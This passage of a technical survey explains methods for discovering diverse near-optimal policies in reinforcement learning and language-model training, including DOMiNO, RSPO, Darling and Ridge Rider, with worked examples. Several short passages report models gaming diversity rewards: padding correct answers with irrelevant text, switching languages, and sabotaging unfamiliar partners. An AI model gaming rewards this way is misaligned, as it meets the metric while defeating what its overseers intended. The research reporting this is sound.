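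The larger test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The maximum score is 25. Lupu and colleagues started from Other-Play, a training method that uses known symmetries of the game to avoid arbitrary conventions.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Best response to a pool of them | 24.17 | 23.66 |
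| Best response to a pool with TrajeDi | 24.22 | 24.09 |

The pool alone made no difference to cross-play. With TrajeDi, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from about 0.6 points to 0.13.

One could also define difference as incompatibility and train policies to score badly with each other. Cui and colleagues found that such policies learn to detect an unfamiliar partner and then sabotage the game, for example by playing unplayable cards. Their own method switches the partner at random at every step, so a policy can't tell when sabotage would be rewarded.

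### DGPO: staying away from the nearest policy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, return to the discriminator from skill discovery but change what it rewards. Mutual information compares each policy with the population's average, so two policies can coincide as long as a third is far away. Diversity-Guided Policy Optimization (DGPO) compares each policy with its closest rival. The reward for reaching state s under policy z is

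min over z′ ≠ z of log [q(z | s) / (q(z | s) + q(z′ | s))],

where q is the discriminator's output. Suppose policies 1 and 2 are identical and policy 3 is easy to recognize. In a state that policy 1 visits, the discriminator gives policies 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. DIAYN's reward is ln(0.5 / 0.33) = 0.41, which is positive. DGPO's is ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same as when the discriminator can't separate any of the policies, and it rises to 0 only when the nearest rival is ruled out.

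DGPO switches between rewards instead of adding them with a fixed weight. When the policies are too similar, they receive only the diversity reward. When they are different enough, they receive only the task reward if their return is still below a target, and both rewards if it has reached the target. The target is usually 90 percent of the return that ordinary training achieves.

In a task with four landmarks and four equally good solutions, DGPO found all four, while DIAYN with the task reward found two. In the Atari game Pong, one DGPO policy waits with its paddle at the bottom of the screen and the other waits at the top. Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained three policies on a task with only two optimal solutions. When they replaced DGPO's diversity measure with mutual information, two of the policies behaved alike and the third differently, yet the mutual-information score was high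 enough to end the search for diversity.

They warn that a discriminator can overfit and separate strategies that look alike, so they evaluated diversity by comparing the agents' positions over an episode, a measure based on their own view of what should count. They still used the discriminator in training, so the warning applies to the reward as well. Their evaluation on Atari and the strategy game StarCraft II is also flawed because it adds up squared distances between pairs of policies, which again favors clusters. Three policies at 0, 0 and 1 score 2, while three evenly spaced policies at 0, 0.5 and 1 score 1.5.

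### Scoring a set of attempts

A single policy that acts at random can also contain several strategies, like the coin-flipper in the maze. Ordinary policy gradient training destroys such mixtures because it scores each attempt separately. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of attempts together:

score = (average return of the set) × (diversity of the set),

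with both factors between 0 and 1. Every attempt in the set then receives the same learning signal. The experiments used sets of four, and diversity was the share of attempts that visited different sets of rooms, or 0 if all four visited the same ones.

If the return of either route in the maze is scaled to 1 and squares take the place of rooms, four trips along the upper route score 1 × 0 = 0, while two trips along each route score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The objective therefore resists collapse onto one route. Hamid and colleagues prove that, in one-step problems, the objective stops concentrating probability on a successful action alone once that action becomes likely enough.

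The product does not guarantee quality, however. If the agent replaces one of those four trips with a walk into a corner, which earns nothing, the average return falls to 0.75, but diversity rises to 0.75 and the score goes up to 0.56. If the corner walk is the only other behavior available, the score is highest when the agent does it in roughly one episode in ten. Hamid and colleagues consider it an advantage that unsuccessful but unusual attempts can earn credit, because they may lead to new strategies. For enumeration, giving them credit means that some of the variety consists of failures.

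They combined the objective with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and applied it to pretrained agents in grid worlds with several rooms. The table shows success rates in percent, first from the usual starting point and then from random positions in rooms that the pretrained agent sometimes visited.

| Task | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO | REINFORCE, new start | PPO, new start | Polychromic PPO, new start |
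|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 73 | 46 | 80 | 41 | 21 | 61 |
| Pick up an object | 40 | 33 | 63 | 22 | 13 | 33 |
| Sequence of instructions | 45 | 32 | 47 | 19 | 17 | 31 |
| Hardest mixed tasks | 33 | 39 | 45 | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Four rooms | 90 | 89 | 92 | 83 | 15 | 89 |

On two tasks, REINFORCE with an added bonus for rarely tried actions was marginally better from the usual start. When given many attempts per task, both standard methods solved fewer tasks than the pretrained agent they started from. The polychromic version matched or beat the pretrained agent at almost every number of attempts.

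### Language models

Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of answers that language models give. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counteracts this with Darling, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity. Darling uses a trained classifier to identify answers that mean the same thing, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun and the other two are unlike any of the rest, the first two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others each have 1.

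| Llama model and training | Distinct answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| with GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| with Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| with GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| with Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% |

When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model answered "Amazon" every time before this training and named three different brands afterward.

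The gain depends on both the diversity reward and a change to GRPO. Li and colleagues stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step that magnifies noise, and neither change does much without the other. The smaller model produced only 3.35 distinct answers with the diversity reward and the division both in place, and 2.28 with neither.

On competition mathematics, Darling raised the chance that a single attempt is correct by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. When the bonus rewarded unusual word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the smaller model earned it by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and its single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below that of GRPO.

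In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) apply the determinant to numerical representations of the answers' meaning. They asked models to recommend a city to visit. The model trained on quality alone kept naming the same city. With average distance as the bonus, two cities dominated, as expected from the argument about clusters. With the determinant, the recommendations spread over many cities.

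The determinant didn't prevent cheating, though. When the reward on math problems depended only on the final answer, the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add irrelevant text to make its responses look different, so Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues had to use a reward model that judges the whole response. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving an answer a diversity reward only if its quality exceeds a threshold set for the prompt. It measures diversity as the distance in meaning to the nearest other answer, and it penalizes known tricks.

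### The price of a weighted bonus

When an objective is a weighted sum of return and novelty, a large enough gain in novelty can offset any loss of return. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the DvD objective as (1 − λ) times the total return plus λ times the determinant. Suppose a population of three already contains both routes through the maze, and its third member can be a copy of the upper route, the policy that bumps into the wall, or the policy that sits in the lower left corner. Suppose also that the corner policy has a similarity of 0.2 to the upper route and 0.3 to the lower.

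| Third policy | Its return | Determinant | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the upper route | 0.729 | 0 | λ is below 0.17 |
| Wall-bumper | 0.663 | 0.32 | λ is between 0.17 and 0.57 |
| Corner-sitter | 0 | 0.82 | λ is above 0.57 |

The "third strategy" is a duplicate, a clumsy version of the first, or a policy that never reaches the exit, depending on the diversity weight the user picked. The same trade-off occurs in language models on a smaller scale. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues raised the diversity weight from 1 to 2 on an instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.82, but the average quality of a single answer fell from 5.92 to 5.42, below the 5.65 of the model trained on quality alone. The methods in the next section replace the weight with a constraint on return, which at least limits how bad an alternative can be.

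The user fixed the population at three, so no value of λ in the table reveals that the maze has only two good routes. With a population of two, the method would find both routes but could not show that there isn't a third. *Diverse Policies Converge in Reward-free Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Huang and Tu, 2023) describes a general scheme that covers DIAYN and DGPO and also takes the number of policies as given. Some methods add policies one at a time, but Lin and colleagues note that the results of these methods depend heavily on how each policy is initialized. Enumeration is meant partly to find the number of distinct high-performing behaviors. Parker-Holder and colleagues equate that number with the right population size and suggest learning it.

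## Requiring every policy to be nearly optimal

Constrained methods drop the diversity weight. They fix the permitted loss of return in advance and maximize diversity within it:

maximize Div(π₁, …, π_M) subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ α · v* for every i,

where v* is the best possible return and α is a fraction that the user chooses. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the near-optimal set. Suppose a task has five strategies with returns of 10, 9.6, 9.1, 8 and 4.

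| α | Lowest return allowed | Strategies admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 10, 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10, 9.6, 9.1 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 10, 9.6, 9.1, 8 |

Requiring near-optimality suits enumeration better than a weighted sum does, because returns alone give no reason to reject any policy on the list. Someone who looked only at returns, and tolerated a loss of 10 percent, would accept any of the three strategies in the middle row. A weighted sum would also admit the strategy worth 4 if it were unusual enough. In the three-by-three maze, no positive α admits the policy that sits in a corner. Clumsy variants are harder to exclude. At α = 0.9, the threshold in the maze is 0.656, so the policy that bumps into a wall still passes with a return of 0.663.

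The constraint applies to the average return, not to each episode. At α = 0.9, a policy may use the strategy worth 4 in one episode out of six, as long as it uses the strategy worth 10 in the other five.

In general, no fixed weight on the return can reproduce the constraint. Suppose the strategy worth 10 earns no diversity reward and the strategy worth 4 earns a diversity reward of 6. With a threshold of 9, the best policy uses the strategy worth 4 one time in six. But an agent that maximizes the diversity reward plus μ times the return should always use the strategy worth 10 if μ is above 1, and always use the strategy worth 4 if μ is below 1. If μ is exactly 1, all mixtures tie. The weight therefore has to keep adjusting to what the policy does. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, call the belief that a well-chosen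 constant would work the "scalarization fallacy".

### When the ratio means nothing

Requiring a fraction of the optimal return is only useful if zero return is a meaningful baseline. If every episode of the five-strategy task added 90 to the return, the returns would be 100, 99.6, 99.1, 98 and 94. The ranking and the gaps would be the same, but α = 0.9 would admit all five strategies. The same problem occurs in the humanoid running task from the previous section, where standing still gets a return of about 5,000 and running well gets about 6,100, so α = 0.8 would admit a policy that stands still.

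Requiring each policy to reach a fixed fraction of the best return doesn't work when that return is negative. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated cheetah to reach a goal, with a penalty at each step equal to its distance from the goal. The best of five policies had a return of −72.3. A threshold of nine tenths of that would be −65.1, which is higher, so even the best policy would fail.

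Subtracting a tolerance, as in J(π) ≥ v* − ε, avoids both problems. Kumar and colleagues write the constraint this way, but they set ε to a tenth of a reference run's return. If that return is negative, ε is negative too and the problem comes back, unless they mean a tenth of the absolute value. Another remedy is to subtract a random policy's return from every return before taking the fraction.

The optimal return is also usually unknown, so in practice the best return seen so far takes its place. If training is stuck at the strategy worth 8, α = 0.9 sets the threshold at 7.2. If training later finds the strategy worth 10, the threshold rises to 9 and the strategy worth 8 no longer qualifies.

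### DOMiNO

The best-known method of this kind is DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality), which Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022). It trains a fixed number of policies at the same time in one network, as skill-discovery methods do.

1. Describe each state and action by a vector of features φ(s, a). For simulated robots, these are the positions and velocities of the joints.
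2. For each policy, compute the expected features ψ, the average of φ over everything the policy does. This is Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a), where d is the occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1.
3. For each policy i, find the policy j whose expected features are nearest.
4. Give policy i the diversity reward φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ), which pushes it away from that neighbor.
5. Train policy i on w times the task reward plus 1 − w times the diversity reward.
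6. Raise w if the policy's return is below α · v*, lower it if the return is above, and repeat.

The first policy always has w = 1. It maximizes return alone, and its current return serves as v*.

Suppose the only feature in the maze is height, which is 1 in the top row, 0 at the start and −1 in the bottom row. The expected height is 0.71 for the upper route and −0.71 for the lower route. If the set contains only these two policies, the upper-route policy receives a diversity reward of 1.42 for each move in the top row and −1.42 for each move in the bottom row.

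A third policy starts out taking the upper route slightly more often than the lower, with an expected height of 0.1. Its nearest neighbor is the upper-route policy, so its reward is −0.61 times the height, which pushes that height back down. It settles as the coin-flipper, which takes each route half the time. This policy is optimal, but ordinary sampled policy gradient training never produces it.

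The weight w comes from a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to enforce a constraint by adding it to the objective as a weighted term. With v* = 10 and α = 0.9, each policy needs a return of at least 9. If a policy's return is 9.6, its weight on the task reward falls, and it moves toward more unusual behavior until its return drops below 9. Then the weight rises again. Because the weight adjusts to each policy's return, the user never has to choose it.

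Zahavy and colleagues also tested a version that stops pushing at a set distance. It multiplies the diversity reward by

1 − (ℓ / ℓ₀)³,

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbor and ℓ₀ is the target. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance and 0 at the target. Beyond the target it is negative, so the policies attract each other. The inspiration is the van der Waals force between atoms.

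The overall objective adds up the squared distances to the nearest neighbors, so it can still score clusters higher than evenly spaced policies. The reward is less prone to this problem because each policy's reward depends only on its own nearest neighbor. Training isn't guaranteed to find the most diverse set, because the theory behind the algorithm covers convex problems and maximizing distances is not a convex problem.

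### What DOMiNO found

With α = 0.9 and ten policies, a simulated two-legged walker rewarded for standing learned to stand on both legs, stand on either leg, lift the free leg forward or backward, spread its legs, and stamp. The returns stayed near the level set by α in both small and large sets. In a set of ten, Zahavy and colleagues could also use the target distance to control the spacing between policies separately from their return.

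They also kept DOMiNO's diversity reward but replaced the adaptive weight with a fixed one. As the two-strategy example suggests, the outcome jumped from all diversity and no return to all return and no diversity, with little in between.

Another experiment used the target distance without constraining return. When the target was large, only small sets of policies could reach it without losing return. This suggests a rough way to count strategies by fixing a target distance and adding policies until returns fall. Methods with a fixed population size otherwise have no way to count them. The count depends on the features and the target distance, and in the maze it would include the coin-flipping policy.

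To test robustness, Zahavy and colleagues changed the robot or its surroundings, ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, and kept the best policy. It got about as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task reward when the changes were small, and 1.5 to 2 times as much when they were large. Ten policies trained together on the task reward alone did about as well as one, which they take as a sign that training found the same policy ten times.

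Lowering α usually increased diversity, but on the walking task it sometimes made the set of policies less diverse. Zahavy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that there may be fewer stable ways to half-walk than to walk. The second is that the multiplier drives each policy's return down to almost exactly α · v*, and the set of policies with exactly that return does not necessarily grow as α falls.

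The second explanation also matters for enumeration, because it means α can alter strategies as well as filter them. The search may return a version of the strategy worth 10 whose return is a full point lower because it was optimized to be different. Further training on the task reward alone would probably undo the change.

### The precursor: one policy at a time

The 2021 method, Diverse Successive Policies, uses the same constraint and a similar multiplier but finds the policies one at a time. The first policy maximizes return and sets v*. Each later policy maximizes a diversity reward computed from the expected features ("successor features") of the policies already found.

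One version of that reward is −φ · ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the average of the earlier policies' expected features. It fails when those features cancel out. In the maze, the expected heights of the two routes average to 0, so a third policy would get zero reward whatever it did. The other version avoids this by comparing the new policy with whichever earlier policy is most similar in the current state.

With α = 0.9, all but one of the policies found for the walker met the constraint. The most useful comparison for diagnosis used a simulated dog rewarded for standing. Policies trained separately without a diversity reward all stood on four legs. With the diversity reward, the dog learned several ways to stand on three legs and still earned a high return. Three-legged standing is therefore near-optimal, but nothing in the experiment suggests that ordinary training would produce it.

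Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity by watching videos because they doubted that a single number could measure it. They also tried a mutual-information reward like the one used in skill discovery. It produced less variety, probably because policies trained for return alone were already easy to tell apart, so the reward gave them little incentive to differ more.

### SMERL: a bonus above the threshold

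SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), by Kumar and colleagues, is an earlier and simpler method. Every policy receives the task reward. A policy whose return is within ε of the optimum also receives DIAYN's reward for being recognizable, multiplied by a fixed weight. With an optimum of 10 and ε = 1, a policy with a return of 9.1 gets this bonus and one with a return of 8.9 does not.

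The argument for SMERL is that each near-optimal policy is the best policy in some altered version of the environment, such as one where an obstacle blocks the usual path. Learning all of them would therefore prepare an agent for all such alterations. The formal result requires at least as many skills as there are near-optimal deterministic policies. Even the maze, with its two good routes, has 128 such policies, while the robot experiments used five skills.

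In those experiments, three simulated robots faced obstacles, were pushed, or had some of their motors disabled. SMERL tried each of its five policies once and kept the best. It was at least as robust as either one policy or five policies trained only for return, in every combination of robot and disturbance. Simply adding the two rewards gave less consistent results.

The returns of the individual cheetah policies, from a single seed, show what a threshold can exclude.

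| Force on a joint | Best policy in training | Worst policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −72.3 | −133.1 |
| 300 | −424.1 | −397.9 |
| 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 |
| 700 | −913.9 | −769.7 |

The policy that looked worst in training was the best of the five at forces of 500 and 700. A strict cutoff at 10 percent below the best would have removed it. SMERL kept it because a policy that falls below the threshold loses only its bonus.

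SMERL's weakness is its fixed weight on the diversity reward. When Zahavy and colleagues combined SMERL's rule with DOMiNO's diversity reward, a well-chosen weight gave results close to DOMiNO's, but the weight that worked for ten policies gave no diversity with any other number of policies.

### Reward switching: the best policy that is new

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, exchange the objective and the constraint. Their method, RSPO, finds one policy at a time and looks for the highest return among policies that differ enough from all earlier ones:

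maximize J(π) subject to D(π, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ.

The difference D measures how unlikely an earlier policy πⱼ is to take the new policy's actions. For one trajectory, it is −Σ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the steps. Suppose the first policy in the maze takes each move of the upper route with 97 percent probability and each of the other moves with 1 percent. It never goes to the bottom row, so suppose it still acts at random there. The upper route then scores 0.12, and the lower route scores 8.8, of which 4.6 comes from the first move.

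RSPO is named for the way it switches between rewards. If δ is 3, it ignores the task reward on any trip along the upper route and instead rewards moves that the first policy would rarely make. Once the agent goes down at the start, its trajectories pass the test and earn the task reward as usual.

A trip along the upper route with one bump into the wall scores 4.7, so it also counts as new. But it reaches the exit a step late and earns 0.656, while the lower route earns 0.729. Because RSPO maximizes return, it should find the lower route first, and produce policies that bump into the wall only after it has found all the good routes. A drop in return from one policy to the next is therefore a hint that the list of good strategies is complete.

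The hint is weaker on simulated robots. The table applies the α constraint to RSPO's results retroactively, taking the first policy's return as the optimum. Returns are averages over three seeds.

| Robot | Returns of policies 1 to 5 | Pass at α = 0.9 | Pass at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 2343, 1790, 1710, 859, 1194 | 1 | 2 |
| Hopper | 1741, 1690, 1428, 1349, 841 | 2 | 4 |
| Walker2d | 1668, 1627, 1258, 1275, 1040 | 2 | 4 |
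| Humanoid | 3146, 3148, 3118, 3072, 2707 | 4 | 5 |

On most of these robots the returns decline gradually, with no clear point where the good strategies end. The fourth cheetah policy is worse than the fifth, so the search does not always find the best remaining strategy first.

RSPO did better where strategies are clearly separate. In a navigation task with four landmarks, it found all four within four iterations, even when their positions, sizes and rewards varied. On a hard StarCraft II map, where two large walking machines face 64 small attackers, six iterations produced six visibly different winning strategies, such as sniping from a cliff or using one machine as bait. Zhou and colleagues identified these strategies by eye. The determinant measure from DvD was a poor guide to visible differences on this map. It gave policies that looked identical a score of 0.981 out of 1, because attacking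 and then moving looks the same as moving and then attacking but consists of different actions.

They also object to constraints on return in games with several players, where stable strategies can have very different payoffs. In their game Monster-Hunt, two players can safely collect apples for 2 points each or catch a monster together for 5 each. A player who meets the monster alone loses 2. Over 20 restarts, ordinary policy gradient training found only apple collecting. RSPO also found waiting for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and chasing it together, which was the best strategy. It needed a second exploration reward to find the chase, given for situations where the task reward differed from what earlier policies had received.

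### Why constrained searches explore too little

A diversity reward can only reinforce alternatives that the agent finds while exploring. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) shows that diversity rewards often fail for this reason on robot arms. One task was to press a button inside a box using any part of the arm. DOMiNO trained five policies per run, and often all five used the same part, though that part varied from seed to seed.

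In this case, ordinary variation between seeds revealed alternatives that the diversity reward missed. The diversity reward produced only variations on one solution because reaching another requires passing through worse behavior. When an arm stops pressing with its gripper and starts to turn its elbow toward the button, its return falls before it rises. The constraint then shifts the weight back to the task reward, and the arm goes back to pressing with its gripper.

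Braun and colleagues' remedy is to search for motions first and train policies afterward. In the first stage, each candidate is a fixed motion, a smooth curve defined by a few control points. An evolutionary search changes the control points, applying the α constraint and rewarding distance from the other motions. Moving one control point changes the whole motion, so the search can jump to a different solution without passing through all the bad ones in between.

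A fixed motion can't react if the object isn't where it should be, so the second stage trains policies with DOMiNO's rewards. Half of each training batch comes from the best quarter of the first-stage motions and half from new experience. The second stage also sets v* to the highest return any policy has reached so far, which keeps the threshold from fluctuating.

On four tasks with five seeds each, the curriculum reached 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest baseline, with a similar return and the same total experience. The diversity measure is the average squared distance to the nearest neighbor, so it shares the bias toward clusters. Still, pictures of the maze task support the result. DOMiNO's policies mostly went around the field of obstacles, while the curriculum's took more distinct paths through it. When the researchers raised the collision penalty in the button task, plain DOMiNO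 learned to avoid the box entirely, while all of the curriculum's policies still pressed the button.

In a control experiment, they trained on the varied motions but left out the diversity reward in the second stage, and the policies became alike again. Training on return did not preserve the alternatives, even though they were good enough to satisfy the constraint.

### Choosing α to map what training produces

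Braun and colleagues consider α easy to set because "75 percent optimal" has an intuitive meaning, which is true for someone who wants usable alternatives and knows how much performance to give up for them. To find out what training could have produced, α has to match how well real runs perform, which isn't a matter of preference.

Real training runs often end at suboptimal policies, which a near-optimality requirement can exclude. In the hardest version of the landmark task, the largest landmark gives a reward of 1, and the progressively smaller ones give 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With α = 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, which excludes the two landmarks that are easiest to find. In Monster-Hunt, a tight α would exclude apple collecting, the only strategy that ordinary training found.

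The right tolerance also varies between tasks. The first policy in each RSPO run comes from PPO without any diversity reward, so its returns show how much ordinary training varies. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 38 percent of the average return for Half-Cheetah and less than 1 percent for Humanoid. At α = 0.9, the list for Half-Cheetah could easily leave out typical runs, while the list for Humanoid would admit policies far worse than any of the three. Training a few ordinary runs and setting the threshold just below the worst of them is a better starting point than choosing a round number, though rare runs could still fall below that threshold.

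Even a well-chosen threshold can't separate the strategies that training produces from those it doesn't. Suppose that, in the task with five strategies, 60 percent of seeds end at the strategy worth 8, 30 percent at 9.1 and 10 percent at 10. With α = 0.9, the list omits the most common outcome. With α = 0.75, it includes all three outcomes but also the strategy worth 9.6, which no seed reaches. Any α that admits the strategy worth 8 also admits the one worth 9.6, because the threshold depends only on return. Whether training reaches a strategy also depends on the path there.

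## Ridge Rider: branching at a saddle point of the loss

Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020) introduced Ridge Rider to find solutions that gradient descent tends to miss. Unlike the methods described so far, it searches the training loss, the function that gradient descent reduces. In reinforcement learning, this loss is usually the negative of the return.

### Slope and curvature

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is

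L(x, y) = −2x² − y² + x⁴ + y⁴/4 + 2x²y².

The gradient lists the slopes in the x and y directions:

∇L = (4x(x² + y² − 1), y(4x² + y² − 2)).

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so if gradient descent starts exactly there, the weights never change.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. Its diagonal entries are −4 + 12x² + 4y² and −2 + 4x² + 3y², and both off-diagonal entries are 8xy. An eigenvector of H is a direction e that H only stretches or flips, so that He = λe. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. The loss curves up along e if λ is positive and down if λ is negative. For a model with n weights, H has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

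This loss has nine stationary points.

| Stationary point | Loss | Curvatures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −4 and −2 | maximum |
| (±1, 0) | −1 | 8 and 2 | minimum |
| (0, ±√2) | −1 | 4 and 4 | minimum |
| (±0.58, ±0.82) | −0.67 | 5.8 and −1.8 | saddle point |

The four minima are equally good, like the two routes through the three-by-three maze. At the origin, the eigenvectors lie along the x-axis, with curvature −4, and the y-axis, with curvature −2.

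The origin is technically a local maximum because the loss curves down in every direction. The method can still branch there, since branching only requires a zero gradient and some negative curvature. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) defines a "strict saddle" by these two conditions and explicitly includes local maxima. A referee for NeurIPS (2020), which published *Ridge Rider*, objected that the paper's first illustration starts at a maximum, but this definition allows it. The method fails at saddles without negative curvature, such as the origin of x² − y⁴. The loss falls along the y-axis, but the curvature along that axis is 0 at the origin, so the method has no direction to follow.

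### Why gradient descent neglects two of the minima

Near the origin, a step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the distance along an eigenvector by 1 − αλ. With α = 0.05, each step multiplies x by 1.2 and y by 1.1. A run that starts at (0.001, 0.01), almost on the y-axis, reaches about (0.09, 0.11) after 25 steps. Soon afterward x overtakes y, and the run ends at (1, 0).

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) compares this process to power iteration, which finds an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix. The component that grows fastest eventually dominates, however small it was at first.

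With very small steps, runs end at (0, √2) or (0, −√2) only if they start in two thin regions around the y-axis. Near the origin, the edges of these regions follow the curves x = ±1.08y². The regions contain about 0.7 percent of the starting points on a circle of radius 0.01 around the origin, and about 0.07 percent on a circle of radius 0.001. Starting closer to the origin makes the imbalance worse because the run takes longer to get away, and x grows relative to y throughout that time. The escape time grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the starting distance, according to *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026).

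Restarting gradient descent many times near a saddle is therefore an inefficient way to enumerate minima. Moving along each eigenvector in both directions finds all four minima in four runs. The loss along the x-axis is −2x² + x⁴, which is lowest at x = ±1, and the loss along the y-axis is −y² + y⁴/4, which is lowest at y = ±√2.

Taking a single step along the y-axis and then switching to ordinary gradient descent would be fragile. At y = 0.1, a sideways error of more than about 0.011 sends the run to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). At y = 0.5, the run can tolerate an error of 0.24. Ridge Rider keeps following the eigenvector, so it can tolerate a much larger error by the time it switches to gradient descent.

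### The algorithm

Parker-Holder and colleagues call an eigenvector that the search follows a ridge. The algorithm keeps an archive of ridges still to explore.

1. Find a suitable stationary point, or a point close to one.
2. Compute the Hessian's eigenvectors there and put those with negative curvature in the archive, or only the few with the most negative curvature. Each can give two entries, one for each direction.
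3. Take an entry from the archive and move a small step along its eigenvector e.
4. Compute the eigenvectors at the new point. Continue along the one that overlaps most with e, meaning that its dot product with e is largest in absolute value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with this ridge until a break condition holds.
6. Add the eigenvectors with negative curvature at the new point to the archive, and return to step 3 with a new entry.

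If no negative curvature is left, gradient descent can finish the run.

The table follows the first ridge of the example loss in steps of 0.2.

| x | Curvature along x | Curvature along y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −3.52 | −1.84 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | −2.08 | −1.36 | −0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | −0.56 | −0.59 |
| 0.8 | 3.68 | 0.56 | −0.87 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | −1 |

It shows why step 4 matches eigenvectors by overlap instead of rank. The x-axis has the most negative curvature at x = 0.4, but the y-axis does by x = 0.6. An algorithm that always followed the most negative curvature would turn sharply between these points. Ridge Rider continues along the x-axis because that axis has an overlap of 1 with the previous direction, while the y-axis has an overlap of 0. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so Ridge Rider must also flip the new vector if it points backward.

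The break condition is a rule of thumb. If the ride stops when the curvature along its direction is no longer negative, it ends at x = 0.6. From there, gradient descent could reach (1, 0), or the search could branch again along y. If the ride stops when the loss no longer falls, it continues to x = 1. In their exact reinforcement learning experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues started with a large step and halved it until the overlap was at least 0.95. They ended the ride if no step was small enough or if the policy stopped improving.

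### The fingerprint and the order of search

A fingerprint records which eigenvector the search chose at each branching point. If the eigenvector with the most negative curvature is number 1, both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the fingerprint [1], and the other two minima have [2]. If the search branches again and chooses the third eigenvector, it appends a 3 to the fingerprint.

Parker-Holder and colleagues say that the fingerprint uniquely identifies the end point except where eigenvalues repeat. As the example shows, the fingerprint must also record which way the search went along each eigenvector. The choice of direction doesn't matter when the two directions mirror each other, as they do here, but otherwise one may lead to a good minimum and the other to a bad one. In their version for cooperative games, they keep whichever direction has the higher return.

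The fingerprints turn a search over continuous weights into a search over a tree. Breadth-first search takes the oldest entry in the archive, so it explores all first choices before any second choice. Depth-first search takes the newest and follows one branch to its end before returning to the others. Parker-Holder and colleagues also suggest choosing entries at random or ranking them by their current loss. *SaddleScape V1.0* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents software for similar searches in physics and chemistry, which uses breadth-first search because depth-first search may run down one path and miss important branches. If every ride is deterministic, the order matters only when the budget runs out before the search exhausts the tree, which is the normal case for a large model.

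### Where to start

The starting point determines which minima the search can find. At the saddle at (0.58, 0.82), only one eigenvector has negative curvature. Following it one way leads toward (1, 0) and the other way toward (0, √2), so a search that starts there misses the other two minima.

Parker-Holder and colleagues start at the point with the smallest gradient among those that every symmetry of the loss leaves in place. They call this point the maximally invariant saddle. A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that doesn't change the loss. In the example, changing the sign of x or of y is a symmetry. Changing the sign of y leaves the minimum at (1, 0) in place, but changing the sign of x moves it to (−1, 0). Only the origin stays in place under both changes.

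The Ridge Rider paper formally defines a symmetry as any one-to-one mapping that preserves the loss, which is too broad. For example, the origin and (√2, 0) have the same loss, so a mapping that swaps only these two points would count as a symmetry. The definition makes sense for structured symmetries such as mirror images and permutations of weights, and the paper's proofs use permutations.

For a neural network in supervised learning, a start with all weights near zero is roughly invariant and usually has a small gradient. For reinforcement learning with a separate table entry for each state and action, they minimize

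‖∇J‖ − λH(π),

where J is the return, H(π) is now the entropy of the policy's actions, and λ is a positive weight. The entropy term favors policies that treat all actions alike.

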